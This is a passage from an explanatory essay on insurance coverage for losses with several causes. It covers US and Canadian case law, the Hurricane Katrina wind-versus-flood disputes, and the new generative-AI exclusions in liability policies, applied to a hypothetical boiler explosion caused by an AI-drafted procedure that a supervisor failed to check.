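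Some decisions go the other way, including some from New York. In *Lalomia*, a boy's motorised bicycle collided with a car, killing the car's driver, and the victim's side sued the boy's father. The father's homeowner's policy excluded damage directly related to the use of a vehicle, but the courts held that it still covered a claim that he had been careless in letting his son have the bicycle. The state's highest court later followed that decision in *Cone*, which concerned a car. In *Mount Vernon* it limited both cases to their facts, without overruling them, because it could not easily reconcile them with the rule for assaults.

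In *Minkler v. Safeco* (2010), a man sued his former Little League coach for sexual abuse and the coach's mother for failing to stop it in her home. The mother's policies excluded intentional acts by "an insured", which included her son, but provided that the insurance applied separately to each person. The California Supreme Court found these terms ambiguous together and held that the son's acts did not remove the mother's cover for her own carelessness. It noted that courts nationwide are split on the effect of clauses that apply insurance separately to each person. The Canadian truck case also supports cover, since the careless clean-up of the site remained covered despite an exclusion for vehicles.

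Most of the American decisions still favour the insurer. A supervision claim has a better chance when the lapse was dangerous apart from the excluded cause, or when another term in the policy creates doubt. The parties could dispute whether the boiler supervisor's lapse meets the first condition. It would have hurt nobody if the draft had been complete, but a human author could have left the same gap.

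Some insurers settle the question in the policy wording. In a case involving Mark McNichol Enterprises, the New York Appellate Division applied an exclusion that extended to "any act or omission in connection with the prevention or suppression" of an assault. The New York Appellate Digest describes another exclusion that expressly named careless hiring and supervision. Such terms leave a policyholder little to argue. But they also help policyholders whose exclusions don't mention a failure to prevent harm, because they show that insurers know how to exclude one.

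### Who has to prove what

The insurer has the burden of proving an exclusion, but when causes combine, the burden can change hands more than once. Harrington describes the sequence that a Florida appeal court set out in 2018 for a property policy covering every cause it doesn't exclude:

1. The policyholder shows that the damage happened while the policy was in force.
2. The insurer tries to prove that an excluded cause was the sole or efficient proximate cause.
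3. If the insurer can show only that an excluded cause was one of several, the policyholder must produce evidence of a covered cause that acted earlier or at the same time.
4. The insurer must then show that this cause contributed little or nothing, or that the policy excluded it too.

These burdens decide cases in which the evidence is poor. Suppose the experts agree that an excluded cause contributed to the loss, but disagree about whether it or a covered cause predominated. Under the efficient proximate cause rule, the insurer has failed to prove its exclusion and will normally have to pay. With an enforceable anti-concurrent causation clause, the insurer could win on the same evidence, because the excluded cause contributed to the loss.

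In a liability claim, the verdict against the policyholder normally establishes that it owes damages, but the jury may have had no reason to separate the causes that matter under the policy. For example, a jury can put 60% of the fault on a company without deciding whether its employee's lapse was independent of a faulty product. If the case settles, there may be no findings, and the company and its insurer may have to litigate causation against each other.

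### Defending a lawsuit that mixes covered and excluded claims

A liability insurer usually promises to defend the policyholder as well as to pay damages. The duty to defend arises at the start of the lawsuit, when nobody has yet proved what caused the injury, so courts apply a more generous test and require the insurer to defend if the claim might turn out to be covered. In the case of the grandfather's truck, Farmers had no duty to defend because it showed that the homeowner's policy could not cover the claim.

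In most American states, an insurer must defend a whole lawsuit if its policy potentially covers even one of the claims. Suppose a company is sued over a faulty product, which its policy excludes, and over careless supervision, which the policy may cover. The company wins at trial, and its defence costs $200,000. The insurer must pay the $200,000, even if the exclusion would have let it refuse to pay damages had the company lost.

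Two insurers can owe a defence at once. In the Ontario Superior Court's *Incerto v. Landry* (2000), the defendant was standing outside a vehicle giving directions when the accident happened. The claims might have succeeded on grounds connected with the vehicle and on other grounds, so both the car insurer and the other liability insurer had to defend. However, Mondaq's *Duty to Defend and Concurrent Causes of Damages* explains that a Canadian insurer need not defend a claim with two alleged causes if its policy excludes liability "contributed to by" one of them.

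An insurer that doubts its policy applies can defend under a reservation of rights, meaning it pays for the defence but may still refuse to pay the award. This can create a conflict of interest, because the insurer is paying for the policyholder's lawyer but may be better off if the evidence at trial points to the excluded cause. California and some other states let the policyholder choose an independent lawyer at the insurer's expense in some of these conflicts.

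### One loss under each rule

Suppose two independent causes were both necessary for a $100,000 loss, and nobody can divide the damage between them. The policy covers one cause and excludes the other, and its limit is high enough to pay the whole loss. The table shows what the insurer would pay. In the row for California liability policies, the covered cause must also be a proximate cause. If that cause depended on the excluded one, as the grandmother's lapse depended on the truck, the insurer would probably pay nothing.

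| Rule | Covered cause predominates | Excluded cause predominates | Neither predominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient proximate cause (California property policies) | $100,000 | $0 | Unsettled, but the insurer must prove the exclusion |
| Concurrent cause (California liability policies) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Concurrent cause when no cause predominates (Florida property policies) | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
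| Exclusion prevails over an equal cause (England) | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| But-for reading of "arising out of" (New York liability exclusions) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Anti-concurrent causation clause, where courts enforce it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

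## The Hurricane Katrina disputes over wind and water

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005. Homeowners' policies there generally covered wind damage and excluded flood damage, and many ruined houses had suffered both. Homeowners and insurers spent years in court disputing how to separate the two and what anti-concurrent causation clauses meant for losses that nobody could separate.

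People could buy flood cover through the federally backed National Flood Insurance Program, but its limits were much lower than those of a good homeowner's policy. Magruder and Margaret Corban of Long Beach, Mississippi, had $750,000 of cover for their house under their homeowner's policy and $250,000 under their flood policy. Whether damage was classed as wind or flood therefore determined how much money was available as well as who paid it. According to Insurance Journal's *Flood Insurance Program Doesn't Know If Payments Covered Wind Damage* (2007), the programme paid nearly $16 billion in flood claims for 2005, about half of everything it had paid since 1978.

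Homeowners first tried to avoid the flood exclusion altogether. Some argued that storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, differs from a flood because wind drives it. But the policies excluded floods "whether or not driven by wind", and the courts readily rejected this argument. Others argued that their policies must cover hurricanes because they included a special hurricane deductible, the amount a homeowner must bear before the insurer pays. Judges answered that the deductible changed the size of a payment but not which losses the policy covered.

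### Leonard and Tuepker

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the first two important rulings in 2007. Both cases came from Mississippi, whose highest court had not yet decided whether an insurer could rely on an anti-concurrent causation clause after a hurricane, so the federal judges had to predict what it would decide.

Mississippi normally applied the efficient proximate cause rule, under which coverage depends on the predominant cause of the loss. In *Leonard v. Nationwide*, the Fifth Circuit predicted that the state would let insurers replace that rule with a policy clause. It found no obstacle in Mississippi's case law, statutes or public policy, and the state's Insurance Commissioner had approved policy forms containing the clause. Nationwide therefore covered only damage "caused exclusively by wind" and owed nothing for damage that wind and water combined to cause.

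The Fifth Circuit followed *Leonard* later that year in *Tuepker v. State Farm Fire & Casualty* (Judge Garwood, 2007). Only the slab of John and Claire Tuepker's home remained. The trial judge had called State Farm's clause ambiguous and ruled that the Tuepkers could recover for any damage they proved wind had caused, even if flooding struck afterwards or at the same time. The Fifth Circuit reversed that part of the ruling, holding that the clause clearly excluded "indivisible damage" from a covered and an excluded cause.

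The two insurers worded their exclusions differently. Nationwide excluded loss "resulting directly or indirectly" from water, even if another cause contributed "concurrently or in any sequence". State Farm excluded "any loss which would not have occurred in the absence of" an excluded event, which is a but-for test, and added that the order of the causes was irrelevant. Garwood thought the difference was not significant.

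The difference between the two exclusions could matter in some cases. Suppose the wind and the surge reach a garden shed at the same moment, and either alone would have flattened it. The homeowner would have lost the shed even without the surge, so State Farm's exclusion, read literally, does not apply. Nationwide's probably does, because water was one of the direct causes.

The but-for wording also led State Farm to concede that the exclusion did not apply to a roof blown off by wind before a surge destroyed the rest of the house, because water had not contributed to the loss of the roof. If only a slab remained, however, proving when the roof came off could be very difficult.

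The Tuepkers never had to go to trial, because they and State Farm had agreed in February 2007 that State Farm would pay one fixed sum if it won the appeal and a significantly larger one if it lost. The Fifth Circuit declined to ask the Mississippi Supreme Court what the clause meant, partly because the Tuepkers had chosen to sue in federal court and partly to avoid delay. As a result, for about two years Mississippi homeowners were subject to a federal court's prediction of their own state's law.

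Lawyers on both sides found fault with *Leonard*. The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, which takes the policyholder's side, argued that the court had "completely missed a proper causation analysis". It quoted David Rossmiller, who agreed with the result but thought the judges were wrong to treat storm surge as the product of concurrent causes, because he considered surge to be water, whatever pushed it ashore.

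### Negligence and the New Orleans levees

In New Orleans, levees along three canals gave way, and at one point about 80% of the city was under water. Policyholders argued that negligence in designing, building and maintaining the levees had caused the flood, and that their policies did not exclude floods caused by people.

Writing for the Fifth Circuit, Judge King (2007) considered four groups of claims in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation*. One came from Xavier University, which put the damage to its campus at more than $30 million. Another was a proposed class action against 13 insurers. Because the court was deciding whether the claims could proceed, it assumed that the levee builders had been negligent and that the water would not have reached the properties without that negligence.

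The trial judge had mostly sided with the policyholders. In an 85-page order, the judge found that "flood" had two reasonable meanings, one limited to natural events and one that also included floods caused by people. Since courts resolve real ambiguities against the insurer, the judge adopted the narrower meaning. The only insurer the judge ruled for was State Farm, whose policy excluded floods regardless of "the cause of the excluded event" and whether it arose from "natural or external forces".

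The policyholders' best precedents concerned burst water mains. Several courts had held that water from a broken pipe was not a "flood", partly because the word suggested a natural event. King accepted those results but thought the canals were different, because a canal, unlike a pipe, is a body of water, and a burst pipe rarely inundates a city. A levee also exists to hold back floodwater, so the water that comes through when it fails is still floodwater.

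King also reasoned that under the policyholders' argument, a natural disaster would no longer count as one if people had failed to prepare for it. Insurers could then hardly ever exclude natural disasters, because somebody could always have built better defenses. The Colorado Supreme Court had already treated water from a failed dam as a flood, and a standard encyclopedia included burst levees in its definition of a flood.

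The policyholders then argued that negligence was the efficient proximate cause of their losses, and that their policies covered negligence. This part of the case matters most for a joint loss because it combines a human lapse with an excluded physical cause. King held that the efficient proximate cause rule did not apply, because it requires at least two distinct forces. Negligence was "only one factor in bringing about the flood" and had done no damage apart from it.

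King relied on a California case in which a policy covered arson but excluded brush fires. An arsonist started a brush fire that damaged the policyholder's property. The policyholder could not recover by calling the fire arson, because the damage had only one cause. Exclusions would mean very little if every description of an event counted as a separate cause.

The court did not decide, and did not need to decide, whether Louisiana allows insurers to contract out of the efficient proximate cause rule. The flood exclusions in the Aegis and Allstate policies had no anti-concurrent causation clause, but the court still held that they excluded the water from the breached levees. A policyholder may therefore lose even if the policy has no such clause, if a judge treats the human lapse as part of the excluded cause.

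That step depends on how the judge divides up the events. In *Sabella*, the California case of the house that sank, the court treated the careless installation of a sewer line as a separate cause from the sinking ground. The cases may be distinguishable because the California builder's carelessness released the water, while the levee builders failed to stop water that a hurricane had already brought. This distinction is not very clear, because a badly built levee also directs water to places it would not otherwise reach.

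Claims Journal reported an estimate that the Fifth Circuit's ruling would save insurers $1 billion. The Louisiana Supreme Court reached the same result in April 2008, in a case brought by Joseph Sher, who owned a five-unit apartment building in New Orleans. Four feet of water had trapped him in the building. After its first inspection, his insurer sent him a cheque for $270.09. A jury awarded him $553,615.50, including penalties, of which $144,300 was for damage to the lower level.

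Justice Traylor (2008), in *Sher v. Lafayette Insurance Co*, held that the policy excluded the damage to the lower level because the exclusion applied to floods whether nature or people caused them. Otherwise, a homeowner inside a levee could recover for damage from the same water while a neighbour outside it could not. Traylor also doubted that people had caused this flood, reasoning that Katrina had caused it and the levees had "failed to prevent the flood". A federal judge managing the remaining New Orleans claims then applied *Sher* to them, according to an order in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Consolidated Litigation*.

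### Corban and the timing of damage

The Corbans lived several hundred feet from the Mississippi coast. Their property had a two-storey house, a garage for several cars, a guest cottage, a gazebo and a potting shed. They claimed $1,607,926 from USAA, which had issued both their homeowner's policy and their federal flood policy.

USAA paid the flood policy's limits, $250,000 for the house and $100,000 for its contents. An engineering firm then reported that flooding and waves had caused all the damage to the first-floor living area. On that basis, USAA covered only some roofs and minor repairs as wind damage, paying $39,971.91 for the buildings under the homeowner's policy. Smaller payments brought the Corbans' total to $433,903.77, leaving $1,174,022.23 of their claim unpaid. Their experts said that wind had destroyed the buildings before the surge arrived.

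The trial judge thought the anti-concurrent causation clause excluded only water damage, but felt obliged to follow the Fifth Circuit's broader reading. The Corbans appealed before trial. Justice Randolph wrote the Mississippi Supreme Court's decision in *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association* (2009), and the other eight justices agreed.

USAA read its own clause fairly generously. For example, if wind opened a roof, rain soaked the carpet, and a surge later destroyed the carpet, USAA said it would still owe the cost of drying and cleaning it, though not the cost of a new one. Nationwide, which took part in the appeal because it had similar policies, objected that USAA would be paying to "dry and clean a carpet that no longer exists".

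The same reasoning applies to a house. Nationwide argued that nobody can determine the loss until the hurricane is over, and that its policies excluded anything the surge would have destroyed anyway. Under this argument, if wind did $300,000 of damage in the morning and the surge demolished the whole house at noon, Nationwide would owe nothing. A neighbour with identical wind damage, whose house stood just beyond the water's reach, would get $300,000.

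The court rejected Nationwide's argument because of when a loss occurs. The policy did not define "loss", so Randolph gave the word its ordinary meaning and held that a loss occurs when the policyholder's property is damaged or destroyed, or when the policyholder is deprived of it. The right to payment becomes fixed at that moment. If wind has caused a covered loss, the insurer's duty to pay "cannot be extinguished by a successive cause or event". Likewise, wind that arrives later cannot turn an excluded flood loss into a covered one.

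The policy's phrase "in any sequence" was the main obstacle because, read broadly, it might have let a later flood cancel the insurer's duty to pay for earlier wind damage. Randolph noted that other terms valued property at "the time of loss" or required the insurer to restore it to its condition just before the loss. Those terms conflicted with the broad reading, and courts resolve such conflicts in the policyholder's favour, so the phrase could not take away a right to payment that had already vested.

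The court would still apply the exclusion if wind and water converged at the same time and together caused a single loss, and the insurer would then owe nothing for that loss. Neither side had offered evidence that this had happened to the Corbans' property, so a jury would have to decide which losses came from wind and which from flood.

The burden of proof could matter as much as the reading of the clause. The Corbans' cover for buildings was "all risk", so they had to prove only that the buildings had suffered physical loss. USAA then had to show that flood was more likely than not a cause. USAA also conceded that it owed for building damage whose cause nobody could determine. The policy covered the contents only against listed perils, so the Corbans had to prove that wind had damaged their furniture. If only a slab remained, the lack of evidence could therefore help them recover for the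 house but prevent them from recovering for its contents.

The table applies the ruling to an invented house worth $400,000, leaving aside deductibles and any flood insurance.

| What the evidence shows about the house | Homeowner's insurer pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wind does $150,000 of damage, then the surge destroys what remains | $150,000 | The right to payment for the wind damage has already vested |
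| The surge does $150,000 of damage, then wind destroys what remains | $250,000 | The later wind damage is a separate loss |
| Wind and surge act together to cause the whole loss | $0 | The anti-concurrent causation clause applies |
| Nobody can tell whether wind or surge caused the loss | $400,000 | The insurer has not proved the exclusion |

The law firm Simpson Thacher described the decision as contrary to the two Fifth Circuit rulings, which is largely correct. The court agreed with the Fifth Circuit that storm surge is flood and that the clause bars cover for a truly concurrent loss, but it disagreed about which losses are concurrent. In its view, wind damage does not become indivisible merely because water later covers the same place.

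Florida Legal Blog's *Supreme Court of Mississippi Issues Important Insurance Opinion Relating To Hurricane Katrina Damage* (2009) noted that people were calling the decision a win for both sides. It quoted Joseph Lavitt, who taught law at Berkeley, as saying that either party might still win. The Corbans had won the right to argue to a jury that the wind came first, but they had not yet proved it.

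### One insurer handling two policies

Under the federal flood programme, private insurers could sell and handle flood policies while the government paid the claims. The same company might also insure the same house against wind and pay those claims itself. If its adjuster, who assessed the damage, blamed flooding for wind damage, the government or the homeowner would bear a cost that the company should have paid.

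Suppose wind alone does $200,000 of damage to a house with $250,000 of flood cover. If the adjuster attributes it all to flood, the homeowner still receives $200,000 and has little reason to complain. The government pays the full amount, and the insurer pays nothing.

If wind and water separately do $300,000 of damage each, the government pays its $250,000 limit whether the adjuster reports $300,000 or $600,000 of flood damage. But if the adjuster attributes all the damage to flooding, the homeowner loses the $300,000 that the insurer should have paid for wind. Homeowners have good reason to sue over this second kind of error, while the first might never be discovered unless someone inside the process reports it.

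Two sisters who had worked as claims adjusters after Katrina, Cori and Kerri Rigsby, accused State Farm of blaming flood, which the government covered, for damage by wind, which State Farm covered (Willamette Law Online, *State Farm Fire and Casualty Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby*, 2016). They took thousands of documents from the insurer. According to Insurance Journal, they said the documents proved that State Farm had doctored engineering reports and submitted fraudulent flood claims. They sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it.

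The sisters won a jury verdict in 2013. The US Supreme Court left it standing in December 2016, as Sherman reported for the Associated Press. The justices considered only whether a court must dismiss a False Claims Act case if someone breaks the rule that keeps it secret at first. They decided 8–0 that it need not, according to SCOTUSblog's *State Farm Fire and Casualty Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016). They did not review how State Farm had handled its claims.

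In August 2022, State Farm and the sisters announced a settlement (State Farm, 2022). Insurance Journal reported that State Farm agreed to pay the federal government $100 million for its "potential liability". The size of the payment suggests the remaining claims worried State Farm, but the settlement does not establish how many houses its adjusters had misclassified.

Federal auditors did not answer that question either, saying the records did not allow it. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined how the flood programme checked its payments. The programme reinspected a sample of properties but had no systematic way to compare wind damage with flood damage. State regulators had collected figures on wind claims, but without the geographical detail needed to match them to flood claims.

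The programme therefore had limited ability to confirm that it had paid only for flood damage. Insurance Journal's *GAO Urges Changes in Wind, Flood Damage Determinations* (2008) reported that the programme's staff had trouble getting private insurers' data on wind. GAO asked Congress to give the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the programme, access to the insurers' assessments, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2008). Critics in Congress had already accused insurers of shifting wind claims to the government. GAO's findings are evidence that such a shift would have been hard to detect, but weaker evidence that it was common.

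The same conflict can arise without any dishonesty. USAA's adjuster in *Corban* saw no need for an engineer's report before paying the flood limits, because the flood damage obviously exceeded them. USAA paid those limits in October 2005 but waited for the engineers before settling most of the wind claim in early 2006. The quick flood payment probably helped the Corbans. But an adjuster who has already attributed a large loss to water may be slower to recognize wind damage, and overlooking wind damage saves the adjuster's employer money.

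### Settlements, legislation and later cases

When the Mississippi Supreme Court decided *Corban* four years after the storm, the Jackson Free Press reported that many homeowners had been unable to prove whether wind or water destroyed their homes and had already settled for a fraction of what the homes were worth. Some of them might have done better under the *Corban* rule, which made the insurer bear the loss when evidence about a building was missing.

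One proposal in Congress would have reduced the need to separate wind from water by adding wind cover to the federal flood programme. With a single policy for both, an adjuster could have measured the damage without deciding what had caused it. But GAO warned that pricing the wind cover would require difficult calculations, including how to pay for years with catastrophic losses. Claims Journal explained that under the bill, H.R. 3121, the programme would have had to stop selling and renewing policies if it needed to borrow money. People who wanted cover after a major storm might therefore have been unable to get it.

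Congress did not adopt that plan, but in 2012 it passed the COASTAL Act, which directs the federal weather agency to model wind and water at places where a storm has left little more than a foundation. The flood programme can then use the results as evidence to estimate its share of the loss.

*Corban* did not settle the law outside Mississippi. Earlier in 2009, Chief Judge Jones (2009) described *Arctic Slope Regional Corp. v. Affiliated FM Insurance*, a dispute over Hurricane Rita's storm surge, as a variation on *Leonard* and *Tuepker*. JD Supra reports that a federal court in Louisiana has since followed *Leonard* and enforced an anti-concurrent causation clause, though it noted that one of the state's appeal courts reads such clauses differently. Whether a homeowner can recover for wind damage that preceded a flood may therefore still depend on the state and the court.

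### Would *Corban* help with a joint loss?

Wind and water often did separate damage at separate times. In the boiler case, the AI's omission and the supervisor's lapse together caused a single explosion and a single set of injuries. No injury can be traced to only one of the two errors, and the lapse did not hurt anyone before the AI's error did. On its face, the reasoning that helped the Corbans therefore does very little for the boiler contractor.

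The contractor's lawyers could point out that the two mistakes happened at different times. For example, the AI might have left out the valve check on Monday, the supervisor approved the draft on Tuesday and the boiler burst on Friday. *Corban* limited the phrase "in any sequence", so perhaps an insurer could not rely on it to deny cover when the causes came one after the other.

But Randolph was concerned with the order of the losses. A policyholder's right to payment vested when they suffered a loss, and nobody had suffered one by Tuesday. Since no covered loss came before the explosion, the policyholder had no vested right for the insurer to take away.

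The contractor has a better argument from another passage, where Randolph wrote that the clause applies only if the covered and excluded perils "contemporaneously converge" and operate together to cause damage. An omission on Monday and an approval on Tuesday are not simultaneous, so a court that read Randolph's words literally would not apply the clause to the boiler loss. The contractor could then argue under Mississippi's ordinary rule that the lapse was the predominant cause.

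That reading seems strained, because Randolph was describing wind and water, which do their damage when they reach a house. The two mistakes in the boiler case did no damage until Friday, when they operated together through one faulty procedure. Randolph also adopted a federal judge's statement that the clause does not apply to "any loss in which the excluded peril of flooding plays no part". In a joint loss, the AI's error always plays a part. State Farm's but-for wording in *Tuepker* would lead to the same result.

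The court said that wind and flood acting together could cause an "indivisible" loss, and that the clause would then apply. A policyholder might also quote the court's refusal to accept that indivisible damage from covered and excluded causes is always outside the policy, but the court was objecting to how the Fifth Circuit had applied the word to separate wind and flood damage.

The opinion's wording mostly supports the pessimistic view for the contractor but does not quite settle the question. The court said that "the same loss with multiple causes is not at issue here", so its remarks about such losses were not necessary to its decision, and a later court could depart from them. The decision also relied on a property policy's terms on repairing and replacing damaged things, which have no close equivalent in the contractor's liability policy.

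*Corban* could be more useful where an AI-related claim contains separate losses. Suppose the technician carelessly cracks a $20,000 water tank before following any of the AI's instructions, and the boiler then bursts and destroys the tank. The technician had already caused a loss without the AI. On the court's reasoning, the later explosion should not cancel cover for the tank, just as a later surge did not cancel cover for a roof. A contractor facing claims from several buildings could likewise separate accidents involving a faulty draft from those where the draft was correct.

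The burden of proof may help in more cases, because missing evidence works against the insurer. Katrina washed away much of the evidence, but the boiler contractor's draft probably still exists and shows the omission. If nobody kept the draft, the insurer might be unable to prove whether the AI left out the valve check or a person deleted it.

The levee cases are a closer match for a joint loss than *Corban*, and they favour the insurer. The supervisor was supposed to keep the AI's errors out of the finished procedure, just as the levees were supposed to keep water out. Both failed, and a court could say, as Traylor did of the levees, that the supervisor's lapse did not create the danger but failed to prevent it. King's worry about exclusions would also carry over. Someone could have caught almost any AI error, so if a missed check always restored cover, an AI exclusion would rarely apply.

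The contractor can still distinguish those cases. They concerned homeowners' insurance, which covered physical damage to houses, and the people who built the New Orleans levees had no connection to that insurance. Here the supervisor works for the policyholder, and carelessness by employees is one of the main risks a business buys liability insurance to cover.

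## AI exclusions, AI policies and which one answers for a joint loss

Whether the boiler contractor's insurer can refuse to pay depends first on the wording of its AI exclusion. The standard American wording excludes injuries arising from generative AI but leaves open what happens when a person was also careless. At least one insurer also excludes losses from poor supervision of AI, which could leave a policyholder with no covered cause of the loss.

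### The ISO endorsements

An endorsement is an amendment that an insurer attaches to a policy. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to attach three optional endorsements on generative AI from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms. PropertyCasualty360 reproduces all three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and also for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some copyright claims.
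- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed operations cover that a business has bought as a separate part.

If the contractor's policy has only CG 40 48, the tenant's injury is still covered. The bodily injury cover in an ordinary general liability policy includes completed operations, so CG 40 47 is the form that could leave the contractor without cover for the injury.

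All three forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI and contain no other causal wording. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* and Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, both law firm guides, describe CG 40 47 as also excluding injury "attributable to" generative AI, but those words are not in the form. None of the forms has an anti-concurrent causation clause either, although ISO puts one in its standard property policy. An insurer therefore has to persuade a court that "arising out of" is enough to exclude a joint loss.

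ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition is the same in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the published version of CG 40 48. It depends on what the system can do, not on what it did in a particular case. If a technician asks a chatbot whether a valve is due for testing and it answers "no", the chatbot is still generative AI. A calendar program that flags the valve every 12 months falls outside the definition because it wasn't trained on data.

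The exclusion can also apply to AI that the policyholder didn't choose to use. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports a warning from analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings. They noted that the definitions do not distinguish a firm's own AI tools from other companies' AI services. If the boiler's manufacturer had used a chatbot to write a faulty manual, the contractor's insurer might invoke the exclusion even though the contractor had never used AI.

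Other endorsements in the same ISO filing give the contractor a useful argument. The new exclusions for assault and human trafficking cover the harm itself, any act or omission by the policyholder "in connection with the prevention or suppression" of it, and negligence in supervising or monitoring the people responsible. The AI forms have no equivalent wording. A court could infer that ISO knew how to exclude a failure to prevent harm and chose not to for AI.

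The insurer could reply that the terms on supervision concern people for whom the policyholder is legally responsible, and that nobody hires or retains software. This explains why ISO did not copy the whole list, but not why it left out the term on failing to prevent harm, which would have needed very little rewriting.

### Berkley's and Hamilton's wordings

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote its own "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy: directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. It excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. There is no anti-concurrent causation clause here either, but Berkley hardly needs one, because the exclusion lists human failings alongside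 the AI's:

- failing to detect content that a third party created with AI
- inadequate policies, practices, procedures or training relating to AI, or having none
- breaching any duty over the use, deployment, detection or containment of AI
- selling, performing or using a product or service that incorporates AI.

Suppose an engineering consultant's policy has this exclusion, and a client loses money because an engineer approved an AI-drafted report without reading it. If the consultant argues that the engineer's carelessness was a separate cause, Berkley can argue that it was a breach of duty over the use of AI or the result of poor training. On that reading, both causes are excluded, so the rules for combining a covered cause with an excluded one don't help the consultant. The term on third-party content could also apply if a subcontractor used AI without telling the consultant.

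According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Hamilton Insurance Group excludes claims that are based on generative AI, arise out of it, or are "in any way involving" its use. That last phrase doesn't obviously require AI to have caused anything. If the boiler contractor's AI had produced a perfect procedure and the technician had ignored it, the injury would not have arisen out of the AI in any ordinary sense, but Hamilton could still say that the claim involved the use of AI.

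| Wording | Required link to AI | Kinds of AI | Is poor human oversight expressly excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's three endorsements | "Arising out of" | Trained systems able to create content or responses | No |
| Berkley | "Based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Almost any system that infers predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes |
| Hamilton | "Based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data from prompts | Not by name, but "in any way involving" may include it |

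Policyholders can try to negotiate narrower terms. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* suggests deleting the words "arising out of" and restoring cover for incidental use of AI, negligence, vicarious liability or bodily injury. For the boiler contractor, an exception for employees' negligence would restore cover, since the supervisor's lapse was negligent. An exception for bodily injury would too, though the insurer would give up much of what CG 40 47 was meant to achieve. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* adds that the endorsement may put a contractor in breach of its contracts with customers or stop it qualifying to bid.

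### How many insurers have adopted them

There is no reliable count of policies with an AI exclusion. The best available figures are for filings, which insurers submit to get state regulators' permission to use a policy form. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). Of these, 2,369 were in force, and 3,955 were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

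An insurer that files one form in 40 states accounts for 40 records, so there are far fewer insurers than records. The records also don't show how many customers have the exclusion. Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) cites the 2,369 records, but they do not support its headline. The article names five large insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April: W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

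Regulators have seldom blocked AI exclusions. In Insuraviews' data for January to April 2026, they approved over 41% of requests and disapproved less than 1%, which implies that most of the rest were awaiting a decision or had been withdrawn. Regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording, a missing definition of generative AI, and terms that removed the insurer's duty to defend.

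Insurers can use an approved form but don't have to, and some will use it only for customers they consider risky. Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, ISO's parent company, said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer also interviewed for the article, expected rapid adoption but thought competition would make some insurers hesitate, because customers may prefer a policy without the exclusion.

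About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the main policy's limit. A contractor whose main policy has no AI exclusion could therefore have one in its umbrella or excess policy without knowing it. If a worse boiler explosion left the contractor owing $3 million and its main policy had a $1 million limit, the main insurer would pay $1 million. An umbrella policy with the exclusion might pay nothing, leaving the contractor to pay the other $2 million.

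Courts have given little guidance so far. McMullin said in July 2026 that there was no leading case on how to interpret the exclusions, and Lyons still described the disputes as a future possibility in December.

### Is the supervisor's lapse independent of the AI?

Suppose the contractor's general liability policy has a $1,000,000 limit and includes CG 40 47. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the vendor, 60% to the contractor and 10% to the tenant, and the state uses several liability. The contractor owes the tenant $600,000 and asks its insurer to pay.

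The insurer argues that there would have been no injury without the AI's draft, because the supervisor would have had no faulty procedure to approve. Shumaker observes that an insurer relying on "arising out of" may only have to show that AI was closely enough connected to the harm, not that it was the only cause. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* gives the similar example of a flawed AI-generated structural calculation that leads to an accident on a building site.

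The insurer can also appeal to the exclusion's purpose, as the Fifth Circuit did in a case about floods and badly built levees. An AI that writes text causes bodily injury only when a person or machine acts on the text, and in many workplaces a person should have checked it first. If cover were restored whenever that check was careless, CG 40 47 would exclude little.

The contractor would argue that courts read exclusions narrowly and that ISO's exclusion has neither an anti-concurrent causation clause nor any mention of careless oversight. It would then cite *Partridge* to argue that the supervisor's negligence was an independent cause that the policy covers. The insurer would compare the supervisor to the grandmother in the California driveway case, whose inattention was negligent only because of the truck.

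The better comparison depends on how one describes the lapse. If the supervisor's mistake was failing to notice what the AI had left out, it depended on the AI. But the contractor can also describe its mistake as servicing a boiler without testing the relief valve. The manual requires that test no matter who writes the procedure, and skipping it would make the contractor liable even if it had never bought software. The danger came from steam behind a stuck valve, whereas in the driveway case the excluded truck itself struck the child.

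The insurer would object that almost any lapse looks independent if it is described generally enough. The grandmother's lapse, for example, could have been described as "failing to watch a child". The court looked instead at what had made her inattention dangerous that day. On the day of the boiler service, the test was missing because the AI had left it out and the supervisor had not put it back.

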